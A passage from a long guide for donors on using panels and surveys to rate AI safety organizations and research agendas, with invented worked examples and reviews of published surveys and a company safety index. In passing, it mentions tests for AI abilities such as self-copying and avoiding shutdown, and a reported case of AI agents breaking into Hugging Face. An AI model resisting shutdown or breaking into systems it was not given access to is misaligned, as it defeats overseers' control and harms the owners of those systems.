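These numbers are slightly too high, because a harsh rater lowers both organizations' scores and the harshness cancels out of the comparison. They would be far lower if "half a standard deviation" referred to the spread of individual scores instead of the spread of merit. At a reliability of 0.2, the gap would then be more than twice as large, and five raters would be right 80 percent of the time. Anyone quoting a required panel size should say which spread they mean.

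Few donors could find 23 independent people who know both organizations well. With three raters and a reliability of 0.2, the better organization would come out ahead 62 percent of the time, and a fourth rater would raise that only to 64 percent. Three raters would pick the better organization 89 percent of the time if the two were two standard deviations apart. A donor with a small panel can therefore act on a large gap in the scores, but should treat a small gap as a tie and choose on other grounds.

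## Telling worldview disagreement from rater noise

Adding raters to a panel averages out noise, but it doesn't resolve disagreements that come from different beliefs about AI. The formulas for panel size treat both as noise. Suppose half the raters expect transformative AI, meaning AI that changes the world about as much as the industrial revolution did, by 2030, and they give a slow research program 3 out of 10. The other half expect it later and give the program 7. The average is 5 whether the panel has six raters or six hundred, although no rater thinks the program deserves a 5. The average also depends on whom the donor invited. If four of the six raters expected transformative AI by 2030, the average would be 4.3.

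### Severity, mood and taste

The book *Noise*, by Kahneman, Sibony and Sunstein, divides unwanted variation in judgments into three kinds. It explains them with a study in which criminal judges sentenced the same set of cases. The average sentence was seven years, but two judges picked at random differed by 3.5 years.

Some judges are harsher than others on every case, which the book calls level noise. The same judge may also be harsher when she is tired or in a hurry, which is occasion noise. Pattern noise is disagreement among judges over which cases deserve the harsher sentence. For example, a generally tough judge may go easy on one type of offense, while a lenient colleague is strict whenever the victim was vulnerable. Sibony and Sunstein think pattern noise is often the largest of the three.

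Grant reviewers seem similar, since differences in harshness explained very little of the disagreement among the Norwegian ones. But a single round of scores can't show how much of the remaining disagreement came from lasting opinions and how much from passing moods.

Worldview disagreement is the part of the stable pattern that groups of raters share. A rater who dislikes a lab because he finds its papers badly written is expressing his own taste, but if everyone who expects transformative AI by 2030 gives the lab a low score, their scores probably follow from that belief. Sibony and Sunstein count all three kinds of variation as error, because a defendant's sentence shouldn't depend on which judge he gets. A donor has a reason to treat the shared patterns differently, because they show which belief about AI a score depends on, and the donor may have an opinion about that belief.

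### Six raters score three organizations twice

In this invented example, six raters score three organizations out of 10, then again six weeks later. Hazel tests AI models for dangerous abilities. Maple is doing research that can't be used before the end of 2030. Rowan wants to start a training program and has sent a vague two-page plan. Before scoring, raters A, B and C said they expected transformative AI by 2030, and D, E and F said they expected it later. Each cell shows the original score and then the repeat.

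| Rater | Expects transformative AI | Hazel | Maple | Rowan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | By 2030 | 9, 9 | 3, 5 | 7, 3 |
| B | By 2030 | 7, 5 | 4, 2 | 4, 8 |
| C | By 2030 | 5, 7 | 2, 2 | 2, 6 |
| D | After 2030 | 8, 8 | 8, 8 | 8, 4 |
| E | After 2030 | 8, 8 | 7, 7 | 6, 2 |
| F | After 2030 | 5, 5 | 6, 6 | 3, 7 |
| Average | | 7, 7 | 5, 5 | 5, 5 |

Maple and Rowan each got original scores of 2, 3, 4, 6, 7 and 8, so a donor who saw only those scores, without the raters' names, couldn't tell the two organizations apart.

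The donor can separate them by calculating the variance of each organization's twelve scores, which is their average squared distance from the organization's overall average. This splits exactly into three parts:

- **Camps:** how far each camp's average is from the overall average
- **Individuals:** how far each rater's own average is from their camp's average
- **Rounds:** how far each score is from that rater's own average

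For Maple, the camp that expects transformative AI by 2030 averages 3 and the other camp averages 7. Both are 2 points from the overall average of 5, so differences between camps contribute 2², or 4, to the variance. A averages 4, which is 1 point above the average for A's camp. D is also 1 point above their camp's average, C and F are 1 point below, and B and E match theirs, so differences between individuals within camps contribute 4/6, or 0.67. Only A and B changed their scores between rounds, and each of their four scores is 1 point from that rater's own average, so changes between rounds contribute 4/12, or 0.33.

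| Source of variance | Hazel | Maple | Rowan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Camps | 0 | 4.00 | 0 |
| Individuals | 2.00 | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| Rounds | 0.33 | 0.33 | 4.00 |
| Total | 2.33 | 5.00 | 4.67 |

The camps account for 80 percent of the variance in Maple's scores, so the raters mostly disagree about Maple because of their worldviews. For Rowan, 86 percent of the variance comes from raters changing their scores between the two rounds. In the first round, the camp that expects transformative AI later rated Rowan higher than the other camp did, by 5.7 to 4.3. When asked again after six weeks, it rated Rowan lower by the same margin. A donor who had seen only the first scores could easily have made up a reason why people with long timelines like training programs.

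Hazel's raters differ mostly as individuals. Part of this is severity, since across all three organizations A and D average a point more than their camps and C and F a point less. Subtracting those differences cuts the individual part of Hazel's variance from 2.00 to 0.67, and the remaining 0.67 is taste. Raters should be compared with their own camp because the higher overall average of the camp that expects transformative AI later comes only from Maple. Both camps gave Hazel an average of 7 and Rowan an average of 5, so neither is more generous in general.

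Three raters per camp is still very few. If beliefs about timing had no effect on scores, one camp would give all three of the highest scores 10 percent of the time, because 2 of the 20 ways to pick three raters out of six do this. Repeating the ratings doesn't remove this problem, since three people who happen to share a taste will still share it six weeks later. With five raters in each camp, the chance that one camp gives all five of the highest scores falls to 2 in 252, or less than 1 percent. The donor also has to define the camps before looking at the scores, because any six different scores can be divided into a high half and a low half, and the donor could easily find something that the people in each half have in common.

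### How far debate moves people

Real disagreements about AI risk are much larger than the one over Maple, and people rarely change their minds. The best evidence comes from a 2022 tournament in which the Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) asked participants to forecast risks to humanity. The median AI expert put the chance of human extinction from AI by 2100 at 3 percent, while the median superforecaster, someone with an outstanding record of predicting nearer events, put it at 0.38 percent. Neither group persuaded the other much, and some readers suspected the groups had not spent long enough on each other's arguments.

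*Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues) describes how FRI followed this up in 2023 with 22 people who disagreed strongly. The 11 "skeptics" were nine superforecasters and two domain experts from the tournament. The 11 "concerned" participants were AI safety researchers and other researchers who knew AI well. FRI began looking for the concerned participants by asking Open Philanthropy, the project's funder, for recommendations.

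Over eight weeks, the participants read background material and argued on an online forum. Every two weeks, they also had a video call with someone from the other group, in which they had to summarize that person's views. The median skeptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median concerned participant spent 31. By the end, both groups could summarize the other's arguments well, so misunderstanding probably wasn't the main cause of their disagreement.

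| Median forecast | Skeptics | Concerned |
|---|---|---|
| AI causes an existential catastrophe by 2100, at the start | 0.10% | 25% |
| The same forecast after eight weeks | 0.12% | 20% |
| AI kills more than 60% of humanity within a five-year period before 2100 | 1% | 32% |
| AI outperforms people at over 95% of economically relevant mental work by 2100 | 90% | 88% |
| AI has a very bad outcome for humanity within 1,000 years | 30% | 40% |
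| Year when AI replaces humans as the main force deciding the future | 2450 | 2045 |

Six of the concerned participants lowered their forecasts of an existential catastrophe, defined as extinction or a collapse lasting at least a million years. Three of the six credited the way governments and the public were responding to GPT-4, which had just come out, so even the small drop from 25 to 20 percent was partly a reaction to the news. Five skeptics raised their forecasts because they had changed their minds, and four lowered theirs.

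The participants also looked for questions whose answers would be known by 2030 and would bring the groups closer together. One of the best was whether evaluators like the nonprofit METR would find that an AI system had dangerous abilities, such as copying itself and avoiding shutdown. Rosenberg and colleagues calculated that learning the answer would, on average, narrow the gap between a typical skeptic and a typical concerned participant from 22.7 percentage points to 21.5.

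Most of the disagreement therefore concerned what happens later, or had little to do with AI in particular. The skeptics assumed that the world usually changes slowly, while the concerned participants started from the fact that the arrival of a smarter species, such as humans, has often wiped out others. The concerned participants also put more trust in theoretical arguments with many steps. An eight-week debate is unlikely to change these habits of thought.

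FRI picked people because they disagreed, so the project can't show how common such disagreement is. Participants changed their views only a little, but this also happens in fields other than AI. In *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries*, about 34 percent of researchers from various fields who had worked with an opponent said at least one side had shifted its beliefs, 24 percent said neither had, and 41 percent gave answers that amounted to "it's complicated".

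People inside AI safety also disagree widely. In May 2021, a MIRI employee sent a short survey to about 117 people working on long-term risks from AI, and 44 replied. For one question, they estimated the chance that the future would be drastically worse than it could have been because AI systems didn't do what the people deploying them intended. The median answer was 30 percent. Respondents from MIRI averaged 80 percent and those from OpenAI about 21 percent, though only five people said they worked at MIRI.

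The wording probably accounts for part of the spread. One respondent couldn't tell whether the question covered a wonderful future that might have been far better, and chose an answer between the two readings. The mix of respondents matters too. Another survey from around that time covered a wider range of AI catastrophes, which should have produced higher answers, but its 75 respondents gave a median of 10 percent. Only one of the 43 who named an employer worked at MIRI, compared with five of 27 in the MIRI employee's survey. The 75-person survey also offered fourteen answers below 10 percent and only two above 90, which may have lowered people's estimates.

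Nobody appears to have repeated the FRI project with new participants, but newer studies using other methods also find large, systematic differences. In *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, Field (2025) surveyed 111 people with machine learning experience and identified two worldviews, one in which AI is a controllable tool and one in which it is an uncontrollable agent. On a scale where 5 means strong agreement, safety researchers averaged 1.6 for the claim that catastrophic risks are overstated, while academics averaged 3.3 and people in industry 3.6. Only about one in ten of those invited replied, and only about ten respondents were safety researchers.

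The two worldviews are also less separate than they sound. Field identified them by looking at which beliefs tend to go together, but the same pattern would appear if people were spread evenly between the two extremes. About 43 percent of respondents agreed that catastrophic risks are overstated, and 77 percent agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about them, so at least 20 percent agreed with both. A donor who sorts raters into two camps should expect some to fit neither.

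### Testing a real panel

A donor can start by asking raters to repeat some of their ratings after about six weeks, when they have had time to forget their original numbers. Two or three organizations per rater are enough. Sempere's researchers often contradicted themselves within a single exercise, so some changes are likely. Each rater should also say whether they have learned anything new, because a changed rating may reflect new information rather than noise. Asking this matters most for raters who are new to the subject. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports that 60 percent of attendees with little prior knowledge raised their estimate of the risk after one event at Harvard, and none lowered it. The few self-described experts who changed their estimates all lowered them.

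The donor also needs to ask what each rater believes about AI, including at least the year by which they think transformative AI is more likely than not and the chance they give to a catastrophe. *Why They Disagree* (Koçak, Puranam and Truong, 2025) offers some guidance on what else to ask. It used language models to compare arguments that guests had made about AI on a popular podcast. Guests with opposing views on existential risk disagreed about forecasts and about what causes what, but rarely about the current facts. For example, the AI researchers Yann LeCun and Roman Yampolskiy both consider human extinction unacceptable and agree on what today's systems can do, but they disagree about how fast abilities will grow and whether people could recover from a failure. Podcast guests may reason differently in private, but "Could we recover from the first serious failure?" is still a good question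 to put to raters.

Raters' risk estimates may explain less about their scores than one would expect. The concerned group's final median estimate was about 170 times the skeptics', but if one lab would remove a tenth of whatever risk there is and another a twentieth, raters in both groups should prefer the first. Several skeptics also considered a 1 percent risk very high. Timelines are more likely to change the ranking, because they affect some organizations much more than others.

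With a dozen or more organizations, the donor can let the scores show which raters think alike. This takes three steps:

1. Subtract each rater's average from their scores, which removes severity.
2. Subtract each organization's average from what is left, which removes the quality that all the raters see.
3. Correlate what remains for every pair of raters.

Ratings from people who share a worldview should correlate positively with one another and negatively with ratings from the opposing camp. If the raters split the same way in their answers about timelines, that disagreement probably explains the difference in their ratings. With only three organizations, as in the example, the correlations would be almost meaningless.

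The most direct test is to ask for conditional ratings, which are scores that assume a stated scenario. The donor could ask, "If transformative AI arrives by 2030, what score would you give Maple?" and then ask the same question for a later arrival. Suppose all six raters answer 1 for an arrival by 2030 and 9 for a later one. A, B and C think there is a 75 percent chance of an arrival by 2030, while D, E and F think it is 25 percent:

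> A, B and C: 0.75 × 1 + 0.25 × 9 = 3
>
> D, E and F: 0.25 × 1 + 0.75 × 9 = 7

These are the two camps' averages for Maple, so disagreement about when transformative AI will arrive explains the whole gap. If A, B and C still gave Maple about 3 in both scenarios while the others gave it 7, the donor would have to look for another cause, such as different views on how useful theoretical research is. The dispute over MIRI's agenda was partly of this kind, since Soares and the advisors disagreed about how hard it would be to align AI without a principled understanding of it.

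The FRI results suggest that a single scenario will often leave much of a disagreement unexplained. The skeptics and the concerned participants were almost equally confident that powerful AI would exist by 2100, but they disagreed about what it would do. A donor may therefore need a second pair of scenarios, such as one in which the first serious failure is recoverable and one in which it isn't. The two scenarios in each pair should together cover every possibility, or some raters will have to score two worlds they don't expect.

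### Whether to fund both sides

Conditional ratings let donors use their own beliefs. A donor who thinks transformative AI is as likely to arrive by 2030 as after it should give Maple a 5. One who is sure it will arrive after 2030 should give Maple a 9, which is higher than any rater's score. The panel's average was also 5, but only because the donor had invited three people from each camp.

Some donors treat a worldview split as a reason to fund the favorites of both camps. This makes sense if extra money does less good as an organization grows. Suppose Maple helps only if transformative AI arrives after 2030, and another group helps only if it arrives by then. For either group, the first $1 million does 10 points of good in the right scenario and the second adds 4. If the scenarios are equally likely, giving $2 million to one group does 0.5 × 14, or 7 points of good on average. Splitting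 the money does 10, because one group is useful in each scenario. But if the donor is 80 percent sure which scenario is coming, giving everything to the matching group does 0.8 × 14, or 11.2. Splitting is better only if the donor is less than about 71 percent sure.

A skeptical donor could reply that if well-informed people still give 0.12 percent and 20 percent after two months of debate, nobody knows the answer, and neither camp's favorites deserve much confidence. *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* describes a theorem that seems to support this. Robert Aumann proved that rational people can't disagree if they share the same priors and have common knowledge of one another's current estimates and rationality. So when experts keep disagreeing, they either started from different priors or aren't responding to one another as ideal reasoners would. FRI's participants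 seem to have different priors, and a donor has no obvious way to check whose are better. Most evidence on forecasting skill comes from questions settled within two years, so the superforecasters' records are weak evidence about the accuracy of their forecasts for 2100. Many participants on both sides were modest about their own long-term forecasts.

The skeptical donor is right about the size of the risk, but keeping the money is also a bet on one view. A donor who doesn't know which camp is right has a reason to split the money between them, or to prefer an organization like Hazel that both camps rate well. That uncertainty is a much better basis for a donation than one rater's enthusiasm. A's rating of Rowan, for example, fell from 7 to 3 within six weeks.

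Funding both sides is riskier when one camp thinks the other's preferred project does harm, for example by helping AI companies build more powerful systems sooner. If several donors can each fund such a project alone, it will get money whenever the most optimistic of them likes it, even if that donor has just made the largest mistake. This problem is called the unilateralist's curse. To guard against it, the donor should also ask the critics to rate the project assuming the scenario its supporters expect, and hold off if the score is still negative.

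## Surveying researchers about agendas and organizations

In 2023, Open Philanthropy used a survey to guard against the unilateralist's curse. One of its program officers wanted to invite proposals for better measurements of what language models can do in practice. She expected the measurements to speed up AI development somewhat, for example by attracting investment, but thought the benefits outweighed this. To find out whether other informed people would want to stop her, she sent a one-page account of the arguments and a few questions to 47 relatively senior people who had worked full time on existential risk from AI for several years.

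Thirty people replied. Twenty-five thought the project was positive or leaned that way, one leaned negative, and four had no idea whether it was positive or negative. Nate Soares was one of the four because he thought such tests might give people a false sense of security. Only 16 said their first instinct had been favorable, and 11 said they had felt torn.

The program officer, who had a lot of influence over grants in the field, had picked the respondents, written the summary of the arguments and asked for names. One critic thought an independent party should have run the survey. The main question also included an instruction to ignore what else she could do with her time, and one firm supporter thought there was about a 50 percent chance that she had something better to do. The replies are good evidence that few people in this group expected the project to do harm, but a donor would need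 to ask a different question to learn whether it deserved the money.

Other surveys have asked researchers about whole agendas. Their results depend just as much on who was asked, how the questions were worded and who didn't reply.

### Deciding whose opinion to measure

A survey's average describes only the people who answered, so a donor has to decide in advance whose opinion matters. For *Key takeaways from our alignment research survey*, Berg, Rosenblatt and Pop (2024) set out to survey alignment researchers, who try to make AI systems pursue the goals people intend. The three work at AE Studio, a company that does its own alignment research. They invited participants on the online forum LessWrong and promised to donate $40 to AI safety groups for each eligible respondent.

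About 125 researchers took part, including people from OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood. Eighteen percent said they led or helped lead an alignment organization. But most respondents were under 30, and roughly 60 percent had been involved in the field for less than two years. Nobody knows how many eligible people saw the post, so the survey has no response rate. Researchers who don't read the forum had little chance of taking part.

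The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a think tank, used a more systematic method. Its *Expert Survey* (O'Brien, Dolan and colleagues, 2025) divided technical work on AI reliability and security into 105 areas. The team then invited people who were first authors on typical papers in each area, along with other experts found through further reading and recommendations. Of the 515 people invited, 53 rated at least one area. The drawback of this method is that it finds experts on an area by looking for people who have chosen to work on it.

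Surveys of leaders cover a much narrower group. Before the 2026 Summit on Existential Security, a small meeting for leaders of work on existential risk, attendees answered questions about the risk, their timelines and how the field should divide its resources. The published results cover the 59 who agreed to share their answers. Their median estimate of the chance of human extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100 was 25 percent. This figure shows donors what many of the people who shape the field's priorities believe. It is weak evidence of what experts in general believe, because people who expect little danger from AI rarely become leaders in AI safety.

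A donor running a new survey should first write down who qualifies, for example anyone who has spent at least a year doing paid work on AI safety. The donor can find names through staff pages, recent papers, grant lists and training programs. If there are too many people to invite, the donor can draw names at random within each agenda, so that the largest agenda doesn't fill the sample. Each person should get their own link, because people forward open ones. O'Brien and colleagues couldn't rule out forwarding, so some of their 53 respondents may not have been among the 515 people they invited.

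### Writing questions that people can answer

The IAPS survey asked respondents to rate, from 1 to 5, how strongly they agreed with two statements about each area. The importance statement was that solving the area's main problems and using the solutions would significantly reduce the risk of AI killing more than 100 people or causing more than $10 billion in damage. The tractability statement was that another $10 million over two years would lead to significant, measurable progress. O'Brien and colleagues multiplied the two average ratings to get a "promise" score of up to 25.

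The question is unusually concrete, and it covers the effect of additional money, which many surveys don't. But 100 deaths is a very low threshold for a donor who mainly worries about extinction. Like scores out of 10, the answers also don't show how much more one area matters than another. The two-year limit counts against slow research, as O'Brien and colleagues acknowledged. They published a separate list of areas that respondents considered important but hard to advance on that budget, such as controlling who can access a model's weights (the numbers that make up the model).

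The form had a "don't know" option and encouraged people to skip unfamiliar areas. Suppose ten people know an area well and all give it a 5, while 40 others have barely heard of it. If everyone has to answer and the 40 choose the neutral 3, the average falls to 3.4. If the 40 choose "don't know" instead, the average stays at 5, and the donor also learns that it comes from only ten people.

Background information in a question can also influence the answers. An earlier survey of leaders in effective altruism asked what percentage of the movement's people and money should go to AI safety, and told them to assume that the current share was 30 percent. Giving that figure made the question clearer but may have anchored the answers.

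Berg and colleagues asked respondents what they thought about each question, then what they believed the community thought. Most respondents didn't expect artificial general intelligence within five years, but they wrongly predicted that most of their colleagues did. They also overestimated how much the community valued high intelligence by a factor of about 2.5. A donor who hears that "everyone in the field" believes something should therefore also ask people for their own views.

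### Dealing with people who don't reply

People who ignore a survey may have different opinions from those who answer it. If a share r of the people invited reply, and a share p of those agree with a statement, the share of all the people invited who agree must lie between two limits:

> Lowest: r × p
>
> Highest: r × p + (1 − r)

In the Open Philanthropy survey, 25 of the 47 people invited are known to have supported the project, and 17 didn't reply. Support among everyone invited was therefore between 53 percent, if all 17 were opposed, and 89 percent, if all 17 were in favor, which is a majority in either case. The IAPS survey had a 10 percent response rate, so a range calculated this way is almost useless. If 80 percent of respondents agreed with something, the true figure for everyone invited could be anywhere from 8 to 98 percent. A donor therefore usually learns more by pursuing 50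 well-chosen people until most of them reply than by emailing 500 and hearing from 50.

Low response also leaves gaps in the results. O'Brien and colleagues invited similar numbers of experts for each category of research, sent reminders and later invited 45 more people in the categories with the fewest replies. Even so, 29 of the 105 areas got too few ratings to be ranked, including testing whether AI can automate AI research and every area in privacy, fairness and ethics. A donor who sees only the ranking could easily assume the experts rated these areas poorly.

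Results by subgroup show whose opinions the average reflects. Of the 43 respondents who described their background, about 36 (84 percent) worked mainly in machine learning or computer science and three (7 percent) in policy. If the 36 rated an area 4.5 on average and the three rated it 3, their combined average would be 4.4, but giving the two groups equal weight would lower it to 3.75. Three people are too few to represent policy experts, so the donor should publish both averages with the number of respondents for each, and recruit more policy experts before relying on either.

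The timing of a survey also matters. The Institute for Security and Technology (IST), another think tank, ran a survey from April 30 to July 15, 2026. In *What 111 National Security Practitioners and Policymakers Actually Think About Artificial Intelligence*, IST's director for AI security policy points out that the survey closed just before OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. Some respondents might have answered differently a week later.

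### What researchers favored

The AE Studio and IAPS surveys recruited people in different ways but produced similar rankings. Berg and colleagues' AE Studio survey found the most enthusiasm for evaluations, which test what AI systems can do and how they behave, and for interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model. It found the least for theoretical approaches. In the IAPS survey, most of the 15 highest-ranked areas involved evaluating, detecting or monitoring harmful abilities, while the mathematical theory of deep learning was near the bottom. Embedded agency, which includes some of the questions MIRI worked on, came 59th out of 76.

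The similarity is some evidence that neither result came from who happened to be recruited. But the surveys took place within about a year of each other, when many safety researchers worked on evaluations. If respondents simply favored their own work, both surveys would have had the same winner.

The exact positions in the IAPS ranking mean much less. Predicting which new abilities will emerge as models grow came first, but only three people rated its importance, and all gave it a 5. If a fourth person had given it a 3, its promise score would have fallen from 21.25 to 19.13, moving it from first to joint fourth. The search for hidden abilities in models came sixth, but sixteen people rated it and they agreed closely, which is much better evidence of expert support than first place on three ratings.

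Broad labels can also mislead a donor. Interpretability was near the top of the AE Studio ranking, but O'Brien and colleagues split it into several areas, which ranked from 13th (testing whether interpretability methods work) to 60th (mapping a model's internal features and circuits). Mapping was also among the areas with the most disagreement. A donor who funded "interpretability" because of the AE Studio survey might have chosen the interpretability area that ranked lowest in the other survey.

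Berg and colleagues used their results to argue for neglected approaches. Respondents generally thought that current research was not on track to solve alignment and left many plausible approaches unexplored. This is a reasonable argument for trying new approaches, though it doesn't show which ones are worth trying. Berg and colleagues openly said that AE Studio pursues neglected approaches too. They also released the anonymized data so that others could check their interpretation. Every survey of this kind should do the same if it can protect respondents' identities.

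### Self-votes, fame and existing funding

Even if researchers are honest when they rate their own agenda highly, a well-funded agenda has more researchers to rate it. It can then do well in a survey largely because donors liked it in the past.

The IAPS survey encouraged self-voting more than most surveys do. O'Brien and colleagues recruited people through their papers, asked them to choose categories they knew well, and told them that the results would guide funders. Because the answers were anonymous, nobody could check whether respondents had favored their own areas. They clearly didn't favor everything in their own categories, since the eleven people who rated the use of control theory (the mathematics of keeping machines stable) in AI safety gave it just 3.1 for importance. But each category contained several areas, so a respondent could still have rated one favorite highly and the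 others low.

In the following invented example, respondents rate two agendas, Aspen and Willow, out of 10. Aspen is large and famous, while Willow is small.

| Respondents | Aspen | Willow |
|---|---|---|
| Work on the agenda | 8 people, average 9 | 1 person, average 9 |
| Have read several of its papers | 4 people, average 6 | 4 people, average 8 |
| Have only heard of it | 8 people, average 8 | 5 people, average 5 |
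| Don't know | 0 people | 10 people |

Aspen's overall average is 8.0 and Willow's is 6.6. Excluding ratings from people who work on the agenda they are rating lowers Aspen's average to 7.3 and Willow's to 6.3, so Aspen's lead shrinks from 1.4 points to 1.0.

The donor can then give more weight to people who have read the papers. If each of them counts three times as much as someone who has only heard of the agenda, the averages become:

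> Aspen: (3 × 4 × 6 + 8 × 8) / (3 × 4 + 8) = 6.8
>
> Willow: (3 × 4 × 8 + 5 × 5) / (3 × 4 + 5) = 7.1

Willow is now slightly ahead. Self-votes explained part of Aspen's lead, but its reputation among people who hadn't read its work explained more of it. If readers count only twice as much as non-readers, Aspen stays ahead by 7.0 to 6.8. Since the order depends on an arbitrary weight, the donor should treat the two agendas as tied or ask more people to read the papers.

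Familiarity with an agenda can also bias ratings. The four people who read Willow's papers may have done so because they already liked the idea. A donor can reduce this bias by choosing a few respondents at random and paying them to read both agendas' best papers before rating them. Researchers who work on Aspen may also mark down Willow as a competitor, so it is worth calculating Willow's average without them too. Anyone whose rating the donor removes can still contribute written comments, since they may know about problems nobody else has noticed.

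None of these corrections shows whether an agenda needs more money. O'Brien and colleagues concluded that tests of dangerous abilities were underfunded relative to their importance, partly because five of the 31 respondents who prioritized these tests wrote that a lack of funding for top talent was the main obstacle. The comments were optional, so the other 26 didn't necessarily disagree, but five comments are weak evidence of a funding gap. By then, Open Philanthropy had already given $25 million to a program for testing AI agents on realistic tasks. Respondents may not know every funder's plans, so the donor should look up the budgets separately.

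### A public panel that grades companies

The Future of Life Institute, which ran the 2015 grants competition, also regularly organizes public ratings of named AI companies. For its *AI Safety Index* (2026), seven volunteer experts graded nine companies. The panel consists of four professors who work on AI at North American universities, a professor in Beijing, the director of an AI governance program at Oxford and the founder of a group that campaigns for AI regulation.

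The institute's staff collected evidence on 37 indicators in six domains, such as risk assessment and whistleblower protection. They drew on public documents, news reports, test results and a survey of the companies. Reviewers graded the domains that matched their expertise and decided for themselves how much each indicator should count. The institute averaged their grades within each domain and then averaged the six domains, with an A worth 4 points and an F worth 0.

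| Company | Score | Grade | Answered the survey |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.66 | C+ | Yes |
| OpenAI | 2.28 | C | Yes |
| Google DeepMind | 2.01 | C | Yes |
| Meta | 1.32 | D+ | Yes |
| Z.ai | 0.88 | D− | Yes |
| Alibaba Cloud | 0.87 | D− | No |
| xAI | 0.65 | F | No |
| DeepSeek | 0.47 | F | No |
| Mistral | 0.33 | F | No |

Every company that answered the survey scored higher than every company that didn't. Careful companies may be more willing to answer, but answering also gave reviewers more evidence and was itself one of the 37 indicators. The Future of Life Institute acknowledges it can't easily tell poor safety practices from poor transparency. A low score is therefore better evidence that a company discloses little than that its systems are dangerous.

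Small differences between companies mean very little. If five reviewers graded a domain and one of them raised a company from D to D+, the company's overall score would rise by 0.3 points divided by five reviewers and six domains, or 0.01, which is the gap between Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud. OpenAI's score is 0.02 below the 2.3 points for a C+, and the report gives it a C in the results table but a C+ in the text.

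Changes in rank need the same caution. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) reported that Meta had climbed from sixth to fourth and xAI had fallen from fourth to seventh. Both had received a D in the previous edition, so they started closer together than their ranks suggest. Between editions, the institute also added two indicators and a new reviewer, and xAI stopped answering the survey.

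The institute keeps individual grades confidential, so outsiders can't calculate how much the reviewers differed. Their comments show at least one disagreement. Some found little to evaluate in the governance of DeepSeek, Z.ai and Mistral, while others noted that these companies had no reported cases of retaliation against whistleblowers. The institute could have prevented some of this disagreement by telling reviewers how to treat missing evidence. It could also publish the highest and lowest grade in each domain without revealing who gave them.

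Comparisons between domains are less reliable than comparisons between companies. Existential safety, which covers plans for controlling AI systems that match or exceed human abilities, got the lowest grades, none above a D+. But different reviewers graded different domains, so stricter reviewers may account for some of the difference. Some panelists also hold strong views on the subject. David Krueger, a professor on the panel, told the Future of Life Institute that the companies' lack of progress toward credible safety plans was "scandalous". He may well be right, but a panel less worried about the risk might have given higher grades on the same evidence.

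The Index is also not fully independent of SaferAI's ratings of the same companies. SaferAI supplied the indicators for the safety frameworks domain and some of the evidence, though the institute's reviewers did the grading.

### Why surveys rarely rate named nonprofits

Open Philanthropy asked researchers about a project, AE Studio about broad research directions, and IAPS about narrow areas of work, but none of them asked for ratings of named AI safety nonprofits. One reason is that few respondents know any one organization well. Even for research areas, the IAPS survey collected only about five ratings per area on average.

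Respondents also have more to lose when they rate organizations than when they rate agendas. A low rating for an agenda offends nobody in particular, but a lab might guess who wrote an anonymous criticism of it. A small nonprofit could also lose a grant because of a low average from four people who barely know it. If organizations expect donors to use the results, they have a reason to ask their staff and friends to fill in the survey.

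The Index avoids some of these problems because its reviewers all get the same file of evidence on each company, and because large companies can survive a bad grade more easily than a nonprofit with three employees. Donors can also give all their reviewers the same file, but they should usually keep ratings of small organizations private and let each organization correct factual errors in its file.

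Ratings of agendas can still help donors decide which organizations to look into. In the IAPS survey, four people gave AI control an average of 4.0 for importance and 4.25 for tractability. Those ratings might lead a donor to consider a control lab such as Redwood, but they don't measure how well Redwood does the work. The donor could then ask people who know the agenda, "Which two groups working on control would make the best use of another $500,000, excluding your own employer and anywhere you have applied for a job? What have you seen them do that makes you think so?"

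## Surveying the people who use an organization's work

People who use an organization's work can report what other raters rarely know, such as whether the work changed a decision, saved them time or gave them something to build on.

Many organizations already survey their users, but few publish enough for a donor to interpret the results. *Do AI safety talent programmes work?* (Thomas-Walters, 2026) checked what 17 AI safety training and career programs had published. Only two gave a response rate for the survey behind their main claims, and none compared participants with similar people who hadn't taken part. The audit prompted ML4Good, which runs AI safety bootcamps, to publish an impact assessment it had previously used only in a funding application.

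### What three surveys asked

In 2025, Epoch AI asked users of its research, whom it called "key stakeholders", how that research had supported their work over the past year, a question that presupposes it had. It published ten of the replies in a report in which it also requested $3 million in donations (Epoch AI, 2026). It did not publish how many people it had asked or how many had answered.

Four of the ten describe a particular use. Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project used Epoch's index of AI capabilities in a model of when very capable AI will arrive. A director at Coefficient Giving used estimates from Epoch's reports in a similar analysis that informs grants. A German policy group relied on Epoch's database of computing clusters for a report that it discussed with senior policymakers. A researcher at Google DeepMind uses a method from a joint paper to understand the company's internal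 models. The other six mostly describe trust, citations or general background.

These replies are good evidence that well-placed people rely on Epoch's data, but no respondent described a decision that the data changed. The Google DeepMind researcher also works for a paying client, since the company had commissioned the joint paper. But a user survey can also miss some of an organization's influence. For example, a German official who acted on the policy group's report may never have heard of Epoch.

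The training program MATS surveyed its alumni in the third quarter of 2025 and analyzed 106 of the 123 replies. It did not give a response rate. When asked how the program had helped, 32 people named better research or technical skills, 30 a stronger résumé, 24 professional connections and 21 a reference from a mentor. MATS's analysts concluded that skills mattered less than connections and credentials, but this is true only if the last three answers are added together. They might have concluded the opposite if the form had listed three kinds of skill and combined connections and credentials into one option.

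The job figures should also be read with caution. Among the 18 respondents from one cohort, 94 percent counted as working at an AI safety organization and 100 percent as working at a frontier AI lab. Either the categories overlap almost completely or the coding contains an error.

Coefficient Giving asked a better question in 2023. Asya reports in *The case for AI safety capacity-building work* that the funder's field-building team asked people who worked on global catastrophic risks, or seemed likely to, for the four most important influences on their careers. The form didn't suggest any answers, so people could name a partner, a book or their own curiosity as easily as a program. Of 329 respondents, 60 percent named something the team was funding. University groups came first, with 25 percent, and the career advice organization 80,000 Hours came second, with 20 percent.

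But the survey covered only people who had entered the field or looked likely to. Someone who took a course and then went into banking had no chance to answer, so the results can't show how many people a program has to reach to change one career.

The question also suits some organizations better than others. Only 12 people named the online forum LessWrong, and five named the research group Rethink Priorities. A forum or a research consultancy may help people more with their work than with choosing a career, so a donor considering funding one should ask its users how they have used it.

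### Who answers and who asks

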